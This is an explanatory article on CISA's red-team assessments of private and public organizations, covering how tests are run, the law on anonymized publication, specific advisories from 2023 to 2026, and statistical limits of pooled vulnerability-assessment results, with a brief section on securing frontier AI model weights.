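# Anonymized publication of government red-team findings against private organizations

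## Government red-team tests of private organizations

A government red team is a group of officials and contractors who attack an organization's computer network, with its permission, to test whether its defenders would notice and stop a real intruder. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs these tests for federal agencies, state and local governments, and private owners of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power and water whose failure would hurt the whole country. CISA gives the organization a private report and occasionally also publishes an account of the test without naming the organization. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) calls the latest of these accounts, from August 2026, rare.

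When a government team breaks into a company's network with the company's consent, it learns how to do it, which raises the question of what the government may tell everyone else. The knowledge could help other companies close the same holes, but it could also help criminals find them. The company's customers may also feel they have some claim to it.

(In AI, "red teaming" usually means prompting a model to see whether it will misbehave. Here the target is a network and the people who run it.)

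### What a red team assessment tests

A red team assessment is an authorized simulated attack meant to test whether an organization can prevent, detect and respond to a real one. Most other security assessments do not measure detection and response.

In a vulnerability scan, a program checks an organization's internet-facing machines for known flaws. DHS's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* and its companion fact sheets, in circulation in 2020, describe CISA's scanning service as continuous and non-intrusive, with machines rescanned after 12 hours if they have a critical flaw and after seven days if no flaws were found. The scans show the owner which machines have known flaws, but not whether the organization would detect an attack.

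The results of a questionnaire depend on what staff believe about their own defenses. CISA's *SLTT Hands On Support* describes the Cyber Resilience Review, for instance, as a voluntary assessment by interview. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026) reported that regional staff will no longer perform that review or five others like it, and that the agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of the second Trump administration. CISA's red team has kept operating so far. When CISA ended some contracts in 2025 and news reports described layoffs, the agency denied having laid off the team and said its work continued without interruption.

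A compliance audit checks whether an organization has the controls that a written standard requires. An organization can do well in an audit and still be easy to break into. At one of the two organizations in the August 2026 advisory, the detection software raised alerts, but the staff did not act on them.

Investigations of real attacks do cover what defenders did, but they start after the damage, and investigators have to reconstruct events from whatever traces the attacker left. A red team has its own log. *Anatomy of a Government Red Team Assessment* (Hill, 2019), a talk by Jason Hill, then a red team lead at CISA, gives a detailed timeline of a test of an unnamed "Agency X". The first infected machine connected back to the team at 9:14 one morning, the team pulled data on every user and group at 10:52, and the machine stopped connecting at 4:25 in the afternoon. The team could only assume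 that the defenders had cut it off, but it knew to the minute what they could have noticed, which an investigator of a real intrusion seldom does.

CISA's most similar test to a red-team test is the risk and vulnerability assessment (RVA), which is shorter and more common. It combines a penetration test (an attempt to break in) with a review of how the organization has set up its operating systems and databases. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) allots one week to attacks from outside the network, one week to attacks from inside, and ten days to the report. The RVA produces a list of weaknesses in order of priority. Each year CISA publishes an analysis of the pooled results, according to its *Cyber Assessments*.

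### From the request to the private report

A private organization has to request a test from CISA. The tests are free, and demand far exceeds supply. In its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, a 2024 filing about its request form, CISA expected 7,500 requests a year from 5,000 organizations across all its scanning and testing services, and called its resources for them "very limited". If CISA accepts a request, it briefs the organization, the organization signs the legal documents, and the two agree on dates and scope.

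They also decide who will be the trusted agents, the few people inside the organization who know about the test. Everyone else, including the security staff, should believe that any intruder they find is real. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and has its own red team, encourages system owners to involve upper leadership so that the exercise keeps a low profile and is a real test of detection.

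Trusted agents keep the test secret and also help run it. In the test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024), they chose the targets, first the address ranges that held the organization's sensitive business systems, then the administrators' workstations and the networks with industrial equipment. They received the red team's report when it found a dangerous vulnerability. They also "deconflicted", which means that when defenders found something that belonged to the test, the agents confirmed it. Late in the exercise, they and the red team agreed that the defenders should stop removing the team and only record what they saw, so that the test could continue.

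The attack has two phases. In the first, the team tries to get in, stay in and reach the chosen systems without being detected. In the November 2024 test, the team started with no knowledge of the organization's technology and had to rely on public sources, as an outsider would. Good defenders can end this phase early. The water utility in the August 2026 advisory shut the team out within minutes. The utility's trusted agents then gave the team access to a machine equivalent to the ones it had lost, so that CISA could see how the defenders would cope with an intruder already inside.

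In the second phase, the team stops hiding and tries to provoke a response. Hill's slides describe 13 deliberately noticeable events that his team set off inside Agency X between October 30 and November 7, 2018. The agency detected four. Antivirus software deleted a malicious file immediately, and three employees reported a simulated ransomware infection within an hour and a half. The agency responded to a new account with full administrative powers after 24 hours, and to an administrator's login on an ordinary workstation after four days. In response to the new account, it prepared to cut a whole group of its networks off from the internet. DHS suggested that it hold back, and the team continued as if the networks had been disconnected.

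These interventions make a red team assessment partly staged, which limits what a published result shows about the defenders. In the November 2024 case, the defenders found much of the team's activity only after CISA had officially notified them of the vulnerability the team had used, so *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* is poor evidence of what they would have caught unprompted. A test that continues after the defenders have stopped the attackers will usually end with the attackers deep inside the network, however good the defense is.

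The exercise takes about three months. Afterwards, CISA presents its findings on site, trains the technical staff and delivers a written report. The report is private between the agency and the organization, and in most cases CISA publishes nothing about the exercise.

### Why publication rests on cooperation

CISA cites two provisions of federal law as its authority for these tests. The first, 6 U.S.C. 652(c)(5) (*Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*), has the agency provide "analyses, expertise, and other technical assistance" to owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The second, 6 U.S.C. 659(c)(6) (*National cybersecurity and communications integration center*), covers technical assistance and risk management support to federal and non-federal bodies. Both contain the words "upon request", so CISA cannot use them to test a private company that has not requested it.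 A company also cannot insist on a test, because section 659 leaves assistance to the director's sole discretion.

Section 659 does give CISA a narrow power to compel disclosure. If CISA finds an exposed device related to critical infrastructure and cannot identify its owner, the director may subpoena the information needed to identify and warn them. The law bars CISA from sharing the owner's identity, except in certain dealings with other federal agencies. Federal agencies are in a weaker position than companies. CISA (2024), for example, described an assessment of a civilian agency that began with a long simulated attack and no notice.

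Section 659 lists sharing analysis and security recommendations with non-federal bodies among CISA's functions, but it also requires CISA to safeguard information about risks against unauthorized disclosure. The agreement with each organization sets the actual terms for publication. DHS promised in its fact sheets not to share attributable information without the organization's written consent, but reserved the right to use anonymized data in reports on trends. According to the 2024 filing, the agreement may even protect the fact that an assessment took place. CISA (2022) also offered organizations that use its services the protections of the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which keeps information that companies volunteer out of public-records releases.

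Naming an organization requires written consent, while publishing a pooled statistic apparently requires nothing further. A detailed account of one unnamed organization falls somewhere in between. CISA released its first such account in February 2023 "in coordination with the assessed organization" (CISA, 2023), and used nearly the same words in November 2024. GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond* describes the same arrangement for both organizations in the August 2026 advisory. "Coordination" could mean anything from sending the organization a courtesy copy to giving it a veto, which would let it remove whatever embarrasses it most. Even without a formal veto, the organization has a good deal of leverage because CISA depends on volunteers. A company that felt exposed by an advisory would not ask for another test, and its competitors might not ask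 for a first one.

### Degrees of disclosure

An agency with findings in hand has more choices than naming the organization or keeping quiet. From most open to least, they are:

- Named: the agency publishes the findings together with the organization's name.
- Unnamed with a sector label: readers learn the industry and no more. The August 2026 advisory concerned one water and wastewater utility and one organization in the government services and facilities sector.
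- Unnamed without a sector label: the February 2023 advisory concerned only a "large critical infrastructure organization" with sites in several parts of the country.
- Aggregate: the agency combines the results of many tests and describes no organization individually, as CISA does each year with its RVAs.
- Unpublished: the findings stay with the agency and the organization.

Within each degree of anonymity, the author still decides how vague to make the identifying details. Hill, for example, told his audience that Agency X was a large government agency with "between 1 and 1,000,000 employees".

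The degrees describe only what a document contains. To indicate who may receive it, CISA uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that show how widely recipients may share a document. The public advisories of 2023 and 2024 are marked TLP:CLEAR, which permits unlimited sharing. An agency could also write a report that names a company and show it only to a dozen cleared readers.

### Defenders and the public

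Two different groups read these publications. Defenders, who run security at other organizations, want to know what to fix, and the name of the tested organization is almost no use to them. WaterISAC, the water industry's center for sharing threat information, did not know which utility the August advisory described, but its *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) still drew several lessons for the industry: utilities should learn what normal activity looks like, give defenders the authority to act quickly, and not store passwords in readable text.

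The public wants assurance, meaning grounds on which an outsider can justifiably believe that a particular organization is secure enough. The public here includes customers, investors, and legislators who have to decide whether an industry needs rules. A household that read the August advisory would learn that one American water utility had caught intruders within 20 minutes, but not whether that was its own utility or whether its own had ever asked for a test.

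Anonymity costs the first group little and the second group nearly everything, so an argument that anonymous publication "works" has to specify for whom.

### Frontier AI developers and the theft of model weights

The arrangement is hardest to maintain in an industry with very few members, such as frontier AI, where only a few companies train the most capable models. These developers most need to protect their model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. The developer may never find out, since a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek noted in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, proposed five security levels based on the strongest attacker a developer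 could probably withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL2 against professionals who go after easy targets, and SL3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 their top-priority operations. Theft by a state is the most feared partly because these attackers are so skilled. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* credits them with expertise years ahead of anything public. A rival government would also gain a technology that Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, describes as becoming part of the backbone of American defense and infrastructure.

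A test like CISA's could answer only part of the question for such a company. The DHS fact sheets describe a team that works for 90 days with publicly available tools. If that team reached the weights, the developer would clearly be far from SL5, but outsiders would learn little from a failed attempt about how the same defenses would hold up against a state with years to work and tools nobody else had seen.

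## Advisories that describe one or two unnamed organizations

The fullest public account of such a test is a single-case advisory, in which CISA describes the test of one or two organizations without naming them. CISA recounts the attack step by step, labeling most steps with a code from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' methods. It then describes what the defenders did and recommends changes for everyone else. The first advisory, from February 2023, is 28 pages long.

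CISA numbers its advisories by year and day, so AA23-059A came out on the 59th day of 2023. The test an advisory describes can be more than a year older than the advisory.

### A large organization that noticed nothing

CISA carried out the test described in advisory AA23-059A over three months in 2022, at a large organization with sites across the United States. The team looked up staff online and sent tailored emails to seven people. It built rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. The meeting page had a button that downloaded the team's software. The ruse worked on two people, at two sites.

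The team read the organization's directory of users and computers from the phished users' machines and found several ordinary accounts with administrator rights over a document server. It also phished one of those account holders, moved to the server, and from there took over the domain controller, which checks log-ins across a Windows network. An intruder who controls it can pass as almost any user. The team then reached six sites and took full control of every workstation connected to the organization's device-management software.

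The trusted agents had chosen two sensitive business systems as targets, which CISA identifies only as SBS 1 and SBS 2. The team reached neither. It had a plan to reach SBS 1 but ran out of time. It found likely passwords for SBS 2 on an administrator's workstation, but a multifactor authentication prompt blocked its attempt to log in.

The multifactor authentication prompt is the most encouraging result in the advisory, and one of CISA's main recommendations is phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. But the first phase of the test ended before the team could try a workaround, so it is unknown whether the prompt would have stopped an intruder who had another six months.

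According to CISA's summary, the organization detected nothing throughout the assessment, even when the team was trying to trigger a response. But according to the detailed findings, which OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* reproduces, only "most" of these deliberate provocations failed. Either way, the main lesson is about monitoring. CISA advises organizations to establish what normal activity on their network looks like, so that they can spot abnormal activity, and to test regularly whether staff follow response procedures.

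CISA also wrote that the organization missed all this despite "a mature cyber posture", and concluded that even mature organizations need continuous testing. The summary does not define maturity, so it is hard to know how surprising this is. An organization could have excellent policies and modern software and still have too few people watching the network.

### Three neighboring cases

In December 2023, CISA published an advisory on a single RVA, the shorter type of test, at a large health care organization with on-premises software. The January 2023 test covered web applications, phishing, databases and wireless networks. CISA disclosed both the sector and the month of the test, which it had not done in February. An RVA is mainly a search for weaknesses, so an account of one is a poor guide to whether staff would have noticed a real intruder.

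AA24-193A, from July 2024, describes a test of a federal civilian agency that had no notice of it, whereas the trusted agents at a private company always know that a test is coming. CISA (2024) used a format called SILENTSHIELD, in which the team imitates a foreign state's hackers, partly to measure how long such hackers could stay in the network. The agency did not detect the team during the first phase, and CISA got as far as a partner organization.

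CISA (2025) also published a joint advisory after a threat hunt at an unnamed organization, which searched for real intruders and did not simulate an attack. Much of the advice also appears in the red-team advisories, such as giving each local administrator account its own password and keeping passwords out of readable files. But a threat hunt does not test whether the defenders would detect an intruder.

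### A known flaw and somebody else's back door

The test behind AA24-326A, which CISA published in November 2024, lasted about three months. CISA's red team first sent tailored emails to 13 people. One replied and ran two malicious files, but a security control that the team had not known about blocked the files. The control also raised an alert, but none of the defenders read it.

The team then searched the organization's internet-facing machines and found a web server running an old, unpatched service. They also found a web shell on that server, a small program that lets whoever finds it run commands on the machine. Someone else had left it there, probably during earlier security testing.

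The organization had not properly separated this server from its internal network. The server also had access to shared storage holding hundreds of users' personal folders, where the organization had switched off a safeguard to accommodate some older systems. The team collected 61 private keys and a readable password. Two of the accounts it could now use had full control of hundreds of servers. The team took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in.

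The defenders did much better here than their counterparts in 2023, although they had help from CISA, which had officially notified the organization of the vulnerability. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the red team from all but four machines. They also noticed that someone was using a powerful key at unusual times. Had the attack been real, they would have had to shut down the server concerned, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. They noticed very little in the Windows part of the network.

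The team reached several sensitive systems, including an interface that operators use to monitor industrial equipment, but found no way to take over the equipment itself. CISA (2024) announced the advisory by mentioning a path "to compromise" this interface, which a hurried reader could take to mean control of the plant.

In the second phase, the team staged 13 events to see who would react. It tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, but a filter probably blocked the transfer, so the team successfully sent the data in smaller pieces. It also ran simulated ransomware on nine users' machines. Two users reported it, five probably just restarted their computers, and one kept closing the ransomware window and carried on working.

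Most of the findings are about configuration, but the most interesting is about management. The security staff had warned that the software on one of the web servers was outdated, and management had accepted the risk. The staff then set up a program for outsiders to report flaws, and one participant broke in through the outdated software, which helped persuade management. The staff put a firewall in front of the server but left it in a mode that only monitored traffic, so it blocked nothing. A vulnerability scan could have found the old software, but it would not have shown why the software was still there after two warnings. The reason is probably more useful to managers elsewhere.

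### "A Tale of Two SOCs"

AA26-237A, published on August 25, 2026, covers Organization A, which is in government services, and Organization B, a water utility. CISA tested both at the same time and, according to WaterISAC, with nearly identical methods. In a summary quoted in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), CISA reports "full domain compromise" at both, meaning that the team controlled the central system of accounts and permissions.

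IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) retraces the attack on Organization A. A web application still had its factory passwords, which let the red team send email from an internal address. Employees trusted the messages, and the team got onto four workstations. It then needed only two default or careless settings to impersonate privileged accounts. Ordinary users could register new computers on the network, and the service that issues digital certificates would give any user a certificate in someone else's name. Afterward, the team found more passwords in readable text and never-expiring keys to the organization's Amazon cloud services.

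CISA also read the security staff's email. According to Starks, the team saw low- and medium-severity alerts about its own activity arrive and nobody respond to them. CISA blamed poor communication between departments ("organizational silos") and thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity than the real ones. Paganini reports that Organization A found out about the intrusion when CISA told it afterwards.

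The title of The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) is slightly inaccurate, because the software at Organization A did detect the team. This matters to anyone deciding which security tools to buy, since Organization A already had a working detection tool.

At Organization B, three users clicked on a malicious link. The security staff investigated the alerts and disconnected the machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team then continued from a substitute machine that the trusted agents provided, which CISA calls an "assume breach" model.

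From that machine, the red team took over the accounts system, the sensitive business systems and the cloud services. It also reached a bastion host, a guarded relay between the office network and the systems that run the plant, where the defenders spotted it again and isolated the machine. According to Trout Software, a security vendor, the weaknesses that let the team get this far included a service account with rights over a domain controller, a readable password in a file, and a relay that accepted another service's password. By the end, the team could read every employee's email from the public internet. Trout Software concludes that the utility's weak point was access control rather than detection.

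"Fully compromised" means something different for the two organizations. The team broke into Organization A and escalated its access from there. At Organization B, the defenders blocked the team's access through phished machines, so it escalated from a starting point that CISA assumed. That assumption was plausible, because an intruder would have needed only one phished machine that the defenders missed.

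Neither organization restricted how programs, as opposed to people, could log in to its cloud services. Microsoft sells a control for this, Conditional Access for workload identities, but CISA said its red team has never seen an organization use it, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). Neither organization had a process for canceling stolen cloud access tokens, which keep a user or program logged in. An intruder can often keep using a stolen token after defenders quarantine the machine it came from, so even a two-minute response may not end the intrusion.

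### What a pair can show and a single case cannot

The February 2023 advisory does not show whether the organization missed everything because its defenders were weak or because CISA's team was very skilled. The 2026 pair largely resolves that question for Organization A. The same agency used similar methods during the same period, and a water utility caught the first machines within 20 minutes, so the attackers' skill does not fully explain Organization A's failure to detect them.

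Both organizations had the same cloud weaknesses, even though Organization B had attentive defenders, which shows that good monitoring does not guarantee good cloud settings. If CISA had published only Organization A's story, those weaknesses would have looked like a symptom of general neglect. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), gaps in identity controls and cloud security can leave an organization vulnerable, as can gaps in the SOC's response.

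Two cases are much weaker evidence about why the outcomes differed. The title of Geller (2026), *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, is causal, as is CISA's explanation for Organization A's silence. But the organizations were in different sectors and presumably also differed in budget, staffing, software and daily alert volume. Any of these differences could account for the result, alone or in combination.

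The attacks also differed somewhat. Organization A's employees received phishing emails from an internal address, and Starks mentions no such advantage in the campaign against Organization B. Organization A's alerts were of low and medium severity. If Organization B's software rated the same kind of activity as more severe, whoever configured it would deserve part of the credit for those times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

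The evidence from inside Organization A is better than the comparison in one respect. CISA directly observed alerts reaching the security staff's email and getting no response, so it did not have to infer the staff's inaction from the outcome. The staff could have discussed an alert by phone, but they did not stop the team. It is harder to establish why they failed to act. Thousands of false alarms are a plausible reason, but so are poor communication, a shortage of staff and a habit of ignoring alerts below high severity. To find out whether false alarms were the cause, CISA could help Organization A reduce them, change nothing else, and test it again. That would be better evidence than an account of a third organization.

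### What CISA reveals and what it leaves out

Each of these advisories gives a different level of detail. The table compares the four private or local organizations that CISA's red team tested, leaving out the federal agency and the health care RVA.

| | February 2023 | November 2024 | August 2026, Organization A | August 2026, Organization B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Critical infrastructure, no sector label | Critical infrastructure, no sector label, but it operates industrial equipment | Government services and facilities | Water and wastewater |
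| Size | "Large" | No label, but hundreds of users and servers | None in Starks's report | None in Starks's report |
| Geography | Several sites across the United States, at least six of them numbered | United States, with operators at two distant sites | United States | United States |
| Time of the test | Three months in 2022 | About three months, year not given | Same time as B; no dates in Starks's report | Same time as A; no dates in Starks's report |
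| Products named | Windows Server 2012 R2, SharePoint, KeePass | Windows Server 2012 R2, Ansible Tower, Office 365 | Amazon Web Services; Conditional Access, as missing | Conditional Access, as missing |
| Left out | Name, device-management vendor, cloud provider, purpose of the two target systems | Name, the vulnerable web product, the maker of the detection software | Name | Name |

CISA's 2023 and 2024 advisories generally name widely used software when the lesson depends on it. Both name Windows Server 2012 R2 because its default settings let ordinary users look up who has administrator rights. CISA did not name the vendor of the device-management software in 2023 or the outdated web product in 2024. Omitting these names gives criminals less information and may also protect the organization, since some of these facts could help a well-informed reader narrow down which organization it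 is. But a company that runs the same web product can't tell from the advisory that it should check its own servers.

CISA also says very little about what the sensitive business systems (SBSs) do. It reports in the first advisory that the team got within one step of SBS 1 and SBS 2, but these could be anything from a payroll database to the controls of a pipeline, so nobody outside can judge how serious the result was. CISA does give exact technical counts, such as the number of machines with one particular risky setting, which was 52 at the first organization and 42 at the second.

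CISA gave no sector label in February 2023, one in December 2023, none in November 2024 and two in August 2026. These choices follow no obvious rule. The inconsistency would make sense if CISA agreed on labels separately with each organization.

### The assessed organization's part in the text

CISA usually says that it releases an advisory in coordination with the assessed organization. In November 2024, it said that the advisory was also "drafted in coordination" with the organization. CISA posted the PDF with a header that seems to be left over from drafting. The header reads TLP:AMBER+STRICT, a marking that forbids recipients to share a document outside their own organization, followed by a note that the text would be published as TLP:CLEAR. A restricted draft therefore existed, and the assessed organization presumably read it.

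It's not clear how much such a reader can change. The phrase doesn't help much, because CISA also used it for the federal agency, which wasn't even told about its test in advance. The text of the advisories is somewhat more informative.

In the summary of its November 2024 advisory, CISA states as a fact that a third party's earlier security assessment had left the web shell behind. Further down, it reports that the organization's defenders had not known about the shell and that it was "likely" left over from the program for reporting flaws. This explanation is plausible, since a participant in that program had broken in through the same flaw. But it came from inside the organization, and it is more comfortable for the organization than the possibility that a criminal had put the shell there. CISA may have dropped the word "likely" only to keep the summary short, but someone who reads only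 the summary will not learn that there was any doubt.

CISA also depended on the organization for some of its evidence. In the second phase of that test, the red team could not fully see how the defenders responded and had no independent referees, so the advisory lists the organization's "reported reactions". The organization could have exaggerated these to look good, but apparently did not, since it reported no reaction to two of the listed events, including an administrator's account moving between machines and domain controllers.

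The passage about management is the best evidence that coordinating an advisory with the organization it describes does not turn it into publicity. CISA wrote that the organization's leaders "minimized the business risk" of a flaw that their own staff had pointed out to them, a criticism few companies would volunteer. The advisory portrays the security staff rather favorably, except that they left the firewall in monitoring mode. CISA does not identify who reviewed the draft, but if the reviewers came from the security department, they may have been happy to see their superiors criticized in print.

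CISA also used the case to argue that software manufacturers should take more responsibility for security, for instance by eliminating default passwords. The facts only partly support this argument. The default settings of Windows Server 2012 R2 helped the red team, but the shared storage was safe by default and the organization had made it unsafe. CISA may therefore shape these advisories as much as the assessed organizations do, and only someone who could compare the private report with the advisory would know what either had removed.

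### Which tests become public

An organization has to ask for a test, and those that ask probably care more about security than those that don't. Publication also depends to some degree on the organization's cooperation, and the ones that did worst have the most reason to withhold it. Both effects would make the published cases look better than the average organization. But CISA wants cases with lessons in them, which favors tests where the defenses failed, and no advisory describes a red team that tried for three months without success. Outsiders don't know how strong each effect is, so they have no good way to correct for them.

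A few remarks in the advisories give an idea of what the unpublished tests look like. In November 2024, CISA wrote that its red team gains access to Active Directory, the central system of accounts on a Windows network, in most of its engagements, and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor the system quickly and effectively. All four organizations in the table lost control of Active Directory, so they seem typical in this respect. Another such remark is that no organization had ever used Microsoft's control for program log-ins. These remarks are more useful than the accounts of individual tests for judging how common a weakness is, because they draw on all the tests that CISA kept private.

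The August 2026 pair may be the least typical. When CISA published it, attacks on water facilities had been in the news for a month, as Starks notes, and the water utility was the organization that did well. There is no evidence that the news influenced the choice. The contrast between the two organizations is a bigger problem. If CISA often tests two organizations at once, the two will usually perform similarly, and such results would not suit an advisory titled "A Tale of Two SOCs". If CISA published this pair because the two differed so much, the advisory exaggerates how much organizations usually differ.

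## Reports that pool many assessments

CISA can choose which individual tests to write about based on their lessons. It has less room to choose in an aggregate report, which combines the results of many tests, because an uneventful test counts as much as a dramatic one. However, an aggregate report doesn't explain why the problems occurred. A pooled figure can show that old software is common, but not that managers at one organization kept it after two warnings.

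CISA's main publication of this kind is its yearly analysis of Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVAs), which leaves out the longer red team assessments. The analysis tallies what the attackers achieved, but none of its percentages measures how often defenders noticed the attack.

### How CISA builds the yearly analysis

According to CISA's *FY2021 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2022), an RVA may include any of penetration testing, web application testing, phishing and similar tricks, wireless testing, reviews of server and database settings, and an evaluation of detection and response. Two organizations in the same pool may therefore have had rather different tests.

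CISA matches the successful steps to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting in or gaining more access rights. For example, a team that logs in with a factory-set password has used the technique "Valid Accounts". CISA calculates a percentage for each technique within its tactic and publishes the results as charts with a written analysis.

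The written analysis follows a "sample attack path" from first entry to data theft. CISA assembles this path from techniques that worked at different organizations, so it does not describe an attack on any single one. The path in CISA's *FY2020 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2021) had six steps, and CISA noted that it "does not directly align" with what its teams did. Later paths have eleven steps. CISA compares the steps with the methods of real hacking groups, which were Iranian in the fiscal 2020 edition, Russian in the next and Chinese in the latest.

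The most common techniques at each step of an attack are not necessarily often used together. In fiscal 2023, the leading technique at each step accounted for 41% of successful entries, 45% of successful attempts to gain more rights, and 27% of successful moves between machines. If the choices were independent, only about 5% of attacks would combine all three. The real share is probably higher, because a team that gets in with a stolen account can often use the same account at later steps. But CISA does not publish the combinations, so defenders who want to know which weaknesses occur together have to read the single-case advisories.

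### The latest edition

CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) covers 143 assessments that CISA conducted with the US Coast Guard, which tests ports and other maritime operators. The teams gained access mostly by logging in with valid credentials.

| Attacker's goal | Leading technique | Share of recorded successes |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Valid accounts | 41% |
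| Staying in | Valid accounts | 42% |
| Gaining more rights | Valid accounts | 45% |
| Moving between machines | Pass the hash | 27% |
| Collecting data | Copying from shared network drives | 42% |
| Taking data out | Using the channel that already controls the infected machine | 41% |

A valid account is a real account whose log-in details the team stole, guessed or found still set to the factory default. Some were former employees' accounts that nobody had removed. In "pass the hash", the intruder logs in with the scrambled copy of a password that the system stores, without learning the password itself. Phishing was the second most common way in. Emailed links accounted for 26% of successful entries, according to the charts in CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024).

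CISA concludes that an intruder can do a lot with a few passwords obtained early. It recommends strong passwords, phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, tighter control of administrators' accounts and monitoring of log-ins. Much of this advice also appears in the single-case advisories, and the pooled results suggest that those cases were not unusual.

No later edition seems to have appeared. CISA released the fiscal 2023 analysis in September 2024, almost a year after the fiscal year ended, and in October 2025 its assessments page still listed that edition as the latest. The newest public figures therefore describe tests more than three years old.

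CISA has published newer pooled figures from its vulnerability scans. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 7,791 critical infrastructure organizations had enrolled in the scanning service by the end of August 2024, and that their average time to fix a flaw had fallen from 60 days to 30 over two years. The pool is much larger, but the scans don't include attempts to break in. Enrollment nearly doubled in those two years, so some of the improvement may come from newcomers that already fixed flaws quickly.

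### What the percentages count

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the fiscal 2022 results under the headline "Most cyberattacks on gov'ts, critical infrastructure involve valid credentials". But the results came from authorized tests, so they are weak evidence about what criminals do. CISA's teams look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the organization's work. A criminal may not care about disruption, and may try a single method on thousands of organizations.

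Each percentage must also be a technique's share of all the successes that the teams recorded, not the share of organizations where it worked, because the percentages for getting in add up to 100, as they do for most other tactics, allowing for rounding. The captions on CISA's charts make this easy to misread by calling each one the technique's "success rate" across 145 assessments, which would normally mean successes divided by attempts. (The written analysis has 143 assessments, and CISA does not explain the difference.) The exact figures for getting in fit a total of 327 successful entries, 135 of them through valid accounts and 86 through phishing links.

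CISA does not publish its counting rule, so the 41% for valid accounts could correspond to very different numbers of organizations. If CISA counted a technique at most once per organization, valid accounts worked at 135 of the 143 organizations, or 94%. If it counted each account separately, the number of organizations could be far lower. CISA's wording also varies. It writes that a trick for capturing passwords on the local network worked "in 13% of assessments", but this figure appears to be another share of successes from the charts.

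The percentages also don't measure how likely a technique is to work. Suppose teams send phishing emails to 100 organizations and get into 20, then try default passwords at 10 organizations and get into all 10. Phishing accounts for 67% of the successful entries and default passwords for 33%, even though the passwords worked every time and phishing worked one time in five. A defender deciding what to fix first would want both success rates, but CISA does not publish the failed attempts.

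The shares add up to 100 percent, so a change in one changes the others. If every organization replaced its default passwords, phishing would account for a larger share of entries even if no more employees clicked on links.

Two of the Coast Guard's figures in the same analysis do count organizations or assessments, which makes them easier to interpret. It found default passwords at 94.4% of the organizations it assessed, and in 89% of its assessments it got into domain administrator accounts by cracking scrambled passwords. The first figure requires at least 18 organizations, and there may not have been many more, since 17 out of 18 and 16 out of 18 round to these two percentages. They are still probably the most alarming numbers in the analysis, but they cover only maritime operators.

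### Which organizations are in the pool

CISA pools assessments of federal agencies, state and local governments, tribal bodies and private companies. It mentions in a footnote that the number of assessments differs between sectors, but it does not publish those numbers or separate results for each sector. A water utility therefore cannot find out from the analysis how other water utilities did.

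The average may not describe any of these groups well. In a hypothetical example, 20% of federal agencies and 80% of local governments have default passwords. If CISA tests 60 agencies and 20 local governments one year, it would find default passwords at 28 of 80 organizations, or 35%. If it tests 20 agencies and 60 local governments the next year, it would find them at 52 of 80, or 65%. The pooled figure would nearly double because CISA tested more local governments, even if no organization had changed its passwords.

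The assessed organizations also differ from the rest of their sector, because they asked for a test and CISA accepted them. In another invented example, 300 of 1,000 organizations have weak security. Of these, 20% ask for a test, perhaps because of a recent scare, compared with 10% of the others. CISA tests all of them, 60 weak organizations and 70 others, so about 46% of the assessed organizations are weak, compared with 30% of all organizations.

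In general, if *w* is the weak share of all organizations and weak ones are *r* times as likely to ask for an assessment, the weak share of the assessed organizations is *rw* / (*rw* + 1 − *w*). The error can also go the other way. If well-defended organizations are twice as likely to ask, because they care more about security, only about 18% of the assessed organizations are weak. Nobody outside CISA knows which case is closer to the truth, and CISA may not know either, since it has no results for organizations that never asked.

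CISA warns readers not to treat the data as "a rigorous statistical representation" of American organizations. On *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*, the page that collects the yearly analyses, it cites the limited sample size as the reason. Sample size is a problem, but a larger sample would not correct for differences between organizations that ask for an assessment and those that don't. In the example, the figure would still be 46% if CISA tested 13,000 organizations instead of 130.

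The changes from year to year are even harder to interpret.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Conducted by | Valid accounts' share of successful entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | CISA | 11.8% |
| 2021 | 112 | CISA | 51% |
| 2022 | 121 | CISA and the Coast Guard | More than half |
| 2023 | 143 | CISA and the Coast Guard | 41% |

The share of successful entries that used valid accounts more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2021. This may not mean that password security suddenly got worse, because CISA also tripled the number of tests and probably tested a different mix of organizations. The 2020 share, 11.8%, also seems to be based on very few cases. That year's percentages fit a total of only 51 successful entries, so six would have used valid accounts.

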